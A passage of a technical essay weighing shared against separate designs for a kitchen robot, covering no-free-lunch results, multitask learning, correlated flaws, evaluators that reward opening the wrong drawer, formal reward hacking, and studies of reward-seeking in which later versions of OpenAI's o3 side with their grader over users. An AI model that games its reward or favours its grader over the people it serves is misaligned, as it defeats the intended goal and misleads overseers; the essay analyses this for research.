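expressivity ≤ log₂|Ω| − 2 × bias²

In a large space, this formula barely limits expressivity. If an algorithm puts half its guesses on one of 2¹⁰²⁰ specifications, its bias towards that specification is about 0.5, and the formula allows an expressivity of up to 1,019.5 bits out of 1,020. A more detailed bound from the same paper gives 511 bits, so the preference actually reduces expressivity by about half.

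Bias and expressivity both describe an algorithm before it knows which task it has. A robot that follows instructions perfectly could have no bias towards any chore and full expressivity across all of them, yet succeed every time. The trade-off limits only what a prior can do alone, so designers can avoid much of it by giving the robot better information about each task.

| Result | What it averages over | What it limits |
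|---|---|---|
| No free lunch for search | All objective functions, or all distributions over them | Average performance, which is the same for every algorithm |
| The p/q_min bound | All pairs of target set and information resource | The share of problems on which one algorithm does well |
| Conservation of bias | All target sets of one size | The sum of an algorithm's biases, which is zero |
| Bias-expressivity trade-off | The information an algorithm may receive, for one target set | Expressivity at a given bias |
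| Mean-saving formula | The tasks that actually occur | The average number of bits a prior saves |

Only the last two can use a real distribution, and only the last averages over real tasks.

### When related tasks still do not help

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) show in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* that sharing does not always work, even when the tasks are closely related. They consider N source tasks with n labelled examples each, plus a target task that the learner wants to do well on. The same classifier is best for all of them, and the tasks differ only in which inputs they contain and how noisy the labels are.

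A learner given the relevance of each source can make its error on the target arbitrarily small if there are enough sources. But Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that a learner given only the data may be unable to guarantee much lower error than it could achieve with the target's own examples, however many sources there are.

Suppose a robot has to learn whether a rare latch opens by pushing or pulling, and the right answer is the same in every kitchen. It gets two demonstrations from each kitchen. In ten informative kitchens, both demonstrations show the latch and are right. In a million noisy kitchens, only 10% of demonstrations show the latch, and those are right 50.01% of the time.

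By chance, about 2,500 noisy kitchens will give two wrong demonstrations of the latch, and about 2,500 will give two right ones. The ten informative kitchens look the same as the second group, so they only make it larger by ten. Random variation typically changes the difference in size between the two groups by about 70, so the robot can't tell which answer is right. Counting all the latch demonstrations doesn't help either. Someone who knew which ten kitchens to trust would know the answer immediately.

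With ten demonstrations per kitchen, the informative kitchens would be easy to identify, because a noisy kitchen would almost never show the latch ten times in a row. The original theorem similarly limits n, the number of examples per task. Its noise parameter β lies between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning less noise. For a single task, the error above the best achievable shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2−β)). The theorem applies only if n is less than 2/β − 1, so with β = 0.5 it covers at most two examples per task.

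### More examples per task

Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, remove this restriction by making the informative sources noisy too. In their construction, each source has a parameter e. An example shows the uncertain input (the latch, say) with probability C × e^β, and its label is right with probability

1/2 + e^(1−β) / (2C)

where C is a constant of at least 2. The informative sources have e = (n√N)^(−1/(2−β)), and the noisy ones have the smaller value (nN)^(−1/(2−β)). The proof requires at least this many tasks:

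N ≥ n^(nβ/(1−β))

With β = 0.5, the condition is N ≥ nⁿ, so ten examples per task require ten billion tasks. The following figures use C = 2.

| | Informative sources | Noisy sources |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | 4.6 million | about 10 billion |
| Examples that show the latch | 2% | 0.04% |
| Labels for the latch that are right | 50.25% | 50.005% |

Most sources of either kind never show the latch in their ten examples, so the robot can't reliably tell the two kinds apart. A majority vote over the informative sources alone would be wrong less than once in a million. A vote over all the data would be wrong about 8% of the time. A better method could improve on that vote, but Hanneke and Xu prove that, under their condition on N, no method that sees only the data can reduce the chance of a wrong answer below some fixed level, however large n is.

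A wrong answer does little harm here, though. The latch is rare and its labels are almost random even in the target task, so getting it wrong adds only one error per 10,000 examples. Sharing data still helps, but less than it would if the learner knew which sources were informative. Hanneke and Xu show that, in this construction, pooling all the data does nearly as well as any method that lacks this information.

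Pooling datasets can work worse than checking each one separately. In another example, one source is clearly informative and all the others have random labels. If the learner pools everything, the random labels swamp the useful ones and its error stays high even as n grows. If it instead checks each dataset separately and keeps only classifiers that fit all of them acceptably, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

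### How a ranking restores the gain

Hanneke and Kpotufe show that a ranking of the sources by relevance to the target is enough to recover nearly all the benefit. The learner doesn't need to know how relevant each source is or where to stop using them. It proceeds as follows:

1. It pools the most relevant dataset with the next one, then the next, and so on, keeping each successive pool.
2. For each pool, it lists the classifiers whose error is too close to the lowest for the data to tell them apart.
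3. It chooses a classifier that appears on every list.

The small, relevant pools rule out answers that only the noisy data would support, and the larger pools add precision where they can. The ranking can have sources in the wrong order on either side of the best stopping point, as long as the right ones come before it. If people know that point, they can mark each source as relevant or not, which takes at most one bit per task, or 300 bits for 300 training tasks. Finding the right marks could take much more effort.

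In some cases, the learner also needs no ranking. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that pooling is nearly optimal when labels have little noise (β = 1). It is also nearly optimal when there are far fewer tasks than examples per task. According to Hanneke and Xu, all the known impossibility results require the number of tasks to grow exponentially with n, and the cases in between are still open.

The new theorem doesn't apply to a kitchen robot with 300 training tasks and 100 demonstrations of each, because at β = 0.5 it would require 10²⁰⁰ tasks. It also doesn't conflict with Baxter's bound, which concerns the average error over tasks rather than the error on one chosen target. But real training tasks may differ in ways that these theorems exclude, such as having different best answers, and then irrelevant data can do harm with far fewer tasks.

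### The reply that real tasks share structure

The usual reply to no-free-lunch theorems is that real-world problems look nothing like a uniform sample of all possible problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Almost all datasets drawn uniformly at random are incompressible, and they prove that no learner can learn much from such data. If the labels are random, a classifier that takes b bits to describe can beat guessing by at most roughly b/n bits per label on n examples. For a million-bit classifier and 100 million examples, the limit is about 0.01 bits per label.

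Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of various real datasets, and most shrank to well below their original size. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small image, and trained a computer vision network on the images. Neighbouring pixels had no meaningful relation to each other, so the assumptions about images built into the network were wrong for this data, but it still predicted well on new rows. They could explain most of this success by the network's bias towards simple solutions.

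A bias toward simple sequences may not depend on training. Language models with random weights produced simple, repetitive sequences much more often than complex ones, and the bias was stronger in trained models.

Goldblum and colleagues recommend flexible models with a mild preference for simple solutions, instead of models that rule solutions out. They combined a small vision network that did well on small datasets with a large one that did well on large datasets, and penalized use of the large one. The combination worked well on both kinds of dataset. A prior of this kind gives some probability to every task, so no task becomes impossible to specify.

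They also argue that choosing among existing priors takes little information. Naming one model out of 100 million takes only 27 bits. Even if an engineer picked the best of those models by testing them all on 20,000 examples, its true error would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error. If the tasks change over time, selecting another existing prior may therefore take much less information than designing a new one.

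### Objections to the reply

Wolpert had already objected to earlier arguments based on Kolmogorov complexity, on the grounds that a preference for short programs is itself a prior over problems. Finding that some algorithms do better under that prior is therefore consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) describes a more basic demand that people justify any prior over learning problems, including the uniform one. It also notes that Wolpert once argued for giving the uniform distribution a special status. In the 2020 review, Wolpert denies that the theorems advocate it.

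A robot's designers can estimate D from records of the chores people request, without settling this question. They still have to assume that next year's chores will resemble this year's, but any other way of planning the design would require a similar assumption.

A more practical difficulty for a shared design is that compressible tasks may have little in common. If each of 50 chores has a short description, then m is small, and designers benefit from this with or without a shared prior. A shared prior can save only what separate designs would repeat. The experiment with tables and images is evidence for a very broad prior, but most of what carried over was a general preference for simplicity. Standard learning methods already have that preference, so including it in a shared prior saves designers nothing further.

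Chores in one kitchen share the same dynamics, and shared dynamics also allow unsupervised meta-training to prepare an agent for unknown tasks. In *RoboCasa365*, training on 300 kitchen tasks helped almost as much on target chores outside that set as on those in it. This is good evidence that a prior can be broad within kitchens, but it does not show how well the prior would work elsewhere.

A pretrained language model can need much more added information for one task than for another. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures this information by the length of the program that adapts the model to a task. A program of 4,358 bits was enough to raise one model to 72.2% on school-level maths problems. Models needed slightly more than ten million bits to reach their best performance at following instructions.

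Further training can make a prior stronger on particular tasks. Before its later stages of training, the model Olmo3-7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best score on the maths problems. Afterwards, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. But those later stages included training data for the same maths test, so the prior probably now contained some of the description that the program had supplied before.

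### Measuring the saving in a real case

Designers don't need to know D or P to find out whether a prior saves work. They can measure the average saving directly:

1. They freeze the prior, then collect the tasks that people request afterwards and choose a random sample of different ones.
2. They specify each task twice, once with the prior and once without it, until the robot reaches the same success rate.
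3. They record the bits, hours or demonstrations each version took and average the differences.
4. They use this average and the full cost of the prior to work out the break-even number.

Measuring how much specification a task needs without the prior is hard. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* reports program lengths only with a pretrained model, because finding the shortest program without one is too difficult. Demonstrations and hours are easier to compare with and without a prior, since a team can train a robot from scratch and count how many it needed.

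The sample also has to be large enough. If the prior saves 400 bits on half the tasks and loses 500 on the other half, the average from a random sample of 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 125 bits at 95% confidence. A sample average of −50 would not show that the prior loses bits overall.

If the saving is small, designers can try to find out why by fitting a new prior to recent tasks and testing it on later ones. Suppose tasks take an average of 1,070 bits with the old prior and 650 with the new one. At least 420 of the 1,070 bits were then due to the old prior's poor fit. If the new prior itself takes 1,000 bits, the total saving will exceed that by the third task. If the new prior does no better than the old one, the tasks may be too varied, or both priors may miss something the tasks have in common.

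The designers could also test whether it is worth finding out which tasks are relevant. They would train one prior on all the available tasks and another only on those an engineer had marked as relevant, then compare the two on the same later tasks. They would count the engineer's hours as part of the effort of making the second prior.

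## What happens when the shared design is flawed

The break-even formula counts the work designers do before a robot goes into use. If a shared body, prior or reward has a flaw, every chore that relies on it may go wrong, and the hours lost to failures and repairs could exceed the hours saved by sharing.

### Inherited defects and monoculture

Developers train a foundation model once on broad data and then adapt it to many uses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) argues that an improvement to the foundation model can benefit everything built on it, but that the adapted models also inherit its defects.

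Reusable reward models can have the same problem. All 114 methods that Liang and colleagues surveyed use CLIP, which matches images with text, or a later foundation model. Some do so indirectly. AnyviewMeter, for example, adapts the evaluator Robometer to work with several cameras, so it could inherit mistakes from both Robometer and the model Robometer is built on.

Sharing can do harm even when the shared design is better than any of the separate ones. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that hire from the same candidates. An algorithm ranks the candidates more accurately than either firm could alone, but if both firms use it, together they may hire weaker candidates than if each made its own ranking. This can happen because the second firm to hire takes the next candidate on the same list instead of making a fresh judgement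 of whoever is left.

This result doesn't carry over directly to a kitchen robot, because its fifty chores do not compete for candidates. It is more relevant when designers use one evaluator to check another, because the check is useful only if the two make different mistakes.

### One expected failure either way

Suppose each of 50 chores has a 2% chance of failing because of a design flaw. If the designs are separate and their flaws independent, the expected number of failed chores is 50 × 0.02 = 1, and the variance is

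50 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.98

With one shared design whose flaw affects everything, either all 50 chores fail, with probability 2%, or none do. The expected number is still 1, but the variance is

50² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 49

| | Separate designs | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.98 | 49 |
| Chance that every chore works | 36% | 98% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 0.3% | 2% |

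If each failed chore does the owner the same harm, the two options are equally good on average. If the maker can't sell the robot until all 50 chores work, the shared design is much better. But someone who depends on the robot for meals would have reason to prefer separate designs, because they might manage without one chore but be in serious trouble if all 50 failed.

Separate designs are rarely independent, though. One team may write all 50 rewards and forget in each of them to penalize spills. Meta-World's designers, for instance, adapted their whole first set of rewards from a single one. If ρ is the correlation between any two chores' flaws, the variance for N chores with flaw probability p is

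N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For the kitchen robot, a correlation of 0.1 raises the variance from 0.98 to 5.8, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 25.

Using language models from different companies to write the rewards may not make the rewards' flaws independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they had different developers. Fifty rewards written separately by language models could therefore have many of the same flaws.

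### Fifty chances to notice a flaw

A defender of shared designs can reply that a flaw which affects many chores is easier to find. If each chore has a 5% chance of revealing it, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 chores does so is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If each chore independently has a 5% chance of revealing a flaw in the shared design, the chance that at least one chore reveals it passes one half at the fourteenth chore. A flaw in the reward for a single chore can show up only in that chore, so the chance of finding it stays at 5%. Designers also repair the shared design only once, while a mistake repeated in 50 separate rewards may need 50 repairs.

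The calculation changes if the same cause can hide a flaw in every chore. Suppose half of all flaws have no visible effect on any chore, and each of the others has a 10% chance of showing up in any given chore. The average is still 5% per chore, but the chance of finding a flaw with 50 chores is now only about 50%, and adding more chores would hardly raise it.

A repair can also cause new failures, because chores that worked before may depend on the old design. If it takes two hours to check a chore, rechecking all 50 takes 100 hours, which may be longer than the repair took. Finding a flaw helps little if nobody can change the design any more, which is more likely with a body than with software.

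### A robot hand without touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025) describes a possible flaw of this kind in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Several companies hoped to teach humanoid robots to use their hands by training them on videos of people at work. Brooks argues that this will not produce humanlike dexterity, because the videos don't record touch or force. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numb fingertips take much longer to do a simple task such as lighting a match.

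If Brooks is right, the flaw affects both the body and the prior. A hand without touch sensors gets no direct signal that a wet glass has begun to slip, and a prior learned from video contains no examples of how slipping feels. The robot also can't compute a reward for a gentle grip if it can't sense how hard it is gripping.

Robot makers have begun to change the hardware. In October 2025, the company Figure introduced a humanoid, Figure 03, with a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams. This suggests that makers can correct the problem in a new generation of robots, but hands already in use would still need refitting or replacement.

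The new sensors would not be enough by themselves either. Demonstrations recorded without touch can't show a robot how to use it, so people may have to record many of them again. The prior and some of the rewards might need changes too.

But missing touch doesn't affect all chores equally. A robot can close a fridge door by sight, and cameras can partly make up for the lack of touch in other chores. If 15 of the 50 chores need touch, the flaw causes at most 15 failures. It is also easy to notice because the robot will keep dropping things. The reply about detection is therefore correct for this flaw, but the assumption that the repair is cheap is wrong.

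### An evaluator that accepts the wrong drawer

A flawed evaluator is easier to replace than a flawed robot hand, but its flaw can be much harder to notice. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot using Robometer as the evaluator. Robometer had done very well at identifying complete attempts in the benchmark by Liang and colleagues. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers counted a "wrong-object failure" if the robot failed the task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further.

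They took the true outcomes from the simulator, which Robometer could not access. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts, with the evaluator frozen. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
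| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another evaluator | +5.9 | +11.6 |

With either evaluator, success and wrong-object failures rose together, so a team that watched only the success rate would have concluded that the training had worked. Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran the policies on a physical arm. After training with Robometer, success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%, compared with 10.0% after training on task completion.

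Robometer also passed the usual test of accuracy, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely above chance. Robometer could detect that a drawer had been opened, but not whether it was the one specified in the instruction. Only about one failure in six was of this kind, so the problem was hard to see in the overall figure.

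### Why both outcomes increased

Many training methods reward high scores but penalize large departures from the starting policy. The ideal result of such training changes the probability of each attempt in proportion to its score:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the attempt's score and β is the strength of the penalty. When training is weak, a type of attempt becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the attempts it competes with.

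Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because in most failures the robot achieved very little. With 1/β set to 2, and assuming every attempt earned exactly the average score for its type, the formula raises successes from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. The measured figures after training were 27% and 25%. Scoring the wrong drawer well above doing nothing was enough for the flaw to spread, even though successes scored slightly higher.

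Luo and colleagues applied this rule to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. Before training, they predicted that the flaw would spread in only one of three arrangements of the cubes and decoys. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, while in the other two it fell from 18% to zero. A team that had tested only those two would have found nothing wrong with the evaluator.

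### Checking and repairing the evaluator

Designers can also apply the rule before training. They run the starting policy, label each attempt by its outcome, and check whether the evaluator scores wrong-object failures higher than the attempts those failures compete with. The rule's predictions were correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, though they made two of the predictions after training.

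Each check used between 120 and 512 attempts. At 120 attempts per chore, people would have to label 6,000 videos for 50 chores. At one minute per video, that would take 100 hours, or two hours per chore. They would also need to know in advance what kinds of failure to look for.

The repair was more general than the check. After each attempt, a program copied the simulator's state, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and gave Robometer images of the result. If the robot had opened the wrong drawer, the images showed that drawer as if it had not moved. With this change, training on the drawer task raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. In the stacking arrangement where the flaw had spread, success rose from 19% to 82% and the robot no longer stacked the wrong cube.

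This supports the claim that designers can repair a shared flaw once, since the same procedure worked for both tasks without human labels. The procedure requires a simulator during training. A simpler repair gave no reward whenever another object moved. It failed on the drawer task because the robot often nudged other drawers while opening the right one.

RoboReward-8B had the same flaw, so choosing a different evaluator would not have been enough. *CriticHack* attributes the problem to missing training examples and recommends training evaluators on failures in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Liang and colleagues note that an evaluator can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover, unless it can infer from the instruction which object or place is meant. Developers who train on similar collections of successful demonstrations may therefore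 produce evaluators with similar flaws.

### Safe for one task, unsafe for another

An evaluator's score is a proxy, a reward that stands in for what designers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when optimizing a proxy could make things worse. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward under policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

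J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if some policy π is worse than another policy π′ by the true reward but better by the proxy. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and no improvement in the proxy can reduce the true reward. The definition applies to a particular environment and a particular set of policies.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is 1 for each. The proxy reward is 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. This pair of rewards is unhackable, because any set of clean rooms that scores higher than another on the proxy is worth at least as much to the owner.

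Suppose a second owner values a clean kitchen at 2. The proxy still assigns a higher value to a clean attic than to a clean kitchen, but this owner prefers the kitchen, so the proxy is hackable for this owner's task even though it is safe for the first owner's.

The proxy can become hackable for the first owner too if the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy gives the first policy 1 and the second 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

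Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the robot can use any policy, including randomized ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A single fixed proxy that distinguishes between policies can therefore be unhackable for 50 tasks only if all the tasks that distinguish between policies rank them the same way, in which case those tasks would hardly differ.

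A reusable evaluator produces a different proxy reward for each instruction, and whether a proxy is hackable depends on both the proxy and the true reward for its task. Showing that the proxy for "open the middle drawer" is unhackable would not show the same of the proxy for "stack the red cube".

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative, because a pair counts as hackable even if training would never find the bad policy. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

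Safe proxies are also easier to find when the robot has fewer options. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies, there is at least one unhackable pair of reward functions that is neither equivalent nor trivial. A stronger gripper adds policies, such as throwing a box instead of pushing it, so it can make a safe proxy hackable even if the proxy's code stays the same. This risk also applies to separate rewards, since they all depend on the same body.

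### A disposition learned across tasks

A learned prior can contain a flaw that nobody specified. Suppose an agent has a fixed amount of practice, split equally among 50 chores. A skill that is useful for only one chore gets a fiftieth of that practice, while a strategy that works for every chore gets all of it. One such strategy, checking that the object moved, is useful. Another is to work out what the scoring system rewards and provide that, which researchers call reward-seeking.

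*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The variety that makes a prior useful for new tasks could therefore also give it a disposition its designers did not intend.

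Reward-seeking makes no difference to behaviour as long as the reward matches what people want. But suppose the task is to open a particular drawer, and the evaluator can't tell one drawer from another. An agent that cares about opening the right drawer will still do so, whereas a reward-seeker may open whichever is easier. The reward-seeker may also exploit scoring mistakes in any other chore where it can identify them.

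This kind of flaw undermines the detection argument. A reward-seeker should score well on all 50 chores, so a team that measures performance with the training reward could see 50 good results and miss the flaw. To detect it, the team would need tests in which the reward and the intended goal favour different actions.

An earlier study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used such a test on versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. The researchers used invented documents to teach each version that its grader liked one thing and that some other authority, such as its users, liked another. Versions from later in training sided with the grader more often.

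*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and the original model were trained differently, so the results don't contradict each other, but reinforcement learning evidently doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking. Neither study tested a robot.

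A shared prior can spread useful habits in the same way as flaws. If varied training favours whatever works everywhere, designers could try to make careful behaviour score better in every training task, for example by penalizing damage in all 50 chores. The prior would then carry that habit to new chores, whereas separate designs would each have to include it.

### What failures and repairs cost in total

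Comparing shared and separate designs requires the total cost of failures and repairs, including failures that happen before anyone notices the flaw. Suppose a flawed chore loses D hours a week and has a chance q of revealing its flaw each week. With separate designs and independent flaws, the expected cost is

N × p × (D/q + r)

where p is the chance of a flaw and r is the time needed to repair and recheck one chore. With a shared design, the expected cost is

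p × (N × D/Q + R), with Q = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Q is the weekly chance that at least one chore reveals the flaw, and R is the time it takes to repair the shared design and recheck every chore.

This example has 50 chores, a 2% chance of a flaw, one hour lost per flawed chore each week, and a 5% weekly chance of detection. A separate repair takes 12 hours, including two for checking, and a shared repair takes 120 hours, including 100 for checking. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

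| Situation | Separate designs, expected hours | Shared design, expected hours |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw can show itself, and designers can repair it | 32 | 3.5 |
| Nothing reveals the flaw for five years | 260 | 260 |
| As in the first row, but the shared flaw is in the body, and 500 robots need four hours of refitting each | 32 | 43 |

In the first row, designers find a flaw in the shared design after about a week and a flaw in a separate design after about 20 weeks. The shared design would still take fewer hours even if it were nine times as likely to have a flaw. In the second row, the averages are equal, but the shared design has a 2% chance of losing 13,000 hours. In the third, refitting the robots takes more time than finding the flaw early saves.

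Researchers could replace these invented figures with measurements:

1. They choose 50 chores. Some teams build one shared design for all of them and other teams build 50 separate designs, with the same total hours for each team.
2. People outside the teams plant flaws in both kinds of design. Some of the flaws reduce the success rate, while others add a harmful side effect as success rises.
3. The teams run their robots for a fixed period without knowing what the flaws are, and record when they notice each one.
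4. They record the hours lost to failures, the hours spent on repairs and rechecking, and any new failures that a repair causes.
5. They repeat the exercise with flaws in the body, the prior and the evaluator, and include the time needed to update robots already in use.

Planting flaws would show how quickly teams find and repair mistakes, but not how often designers make them. The rate of serious flaws is harder to measure for shared designs because each team produces only one. If 20 teams built shared designs and none had a serious flaw, the true chance of one could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The 20 teams making separate designs would produce 1,000, enough for a much more precise estimate if their flaws were independent.
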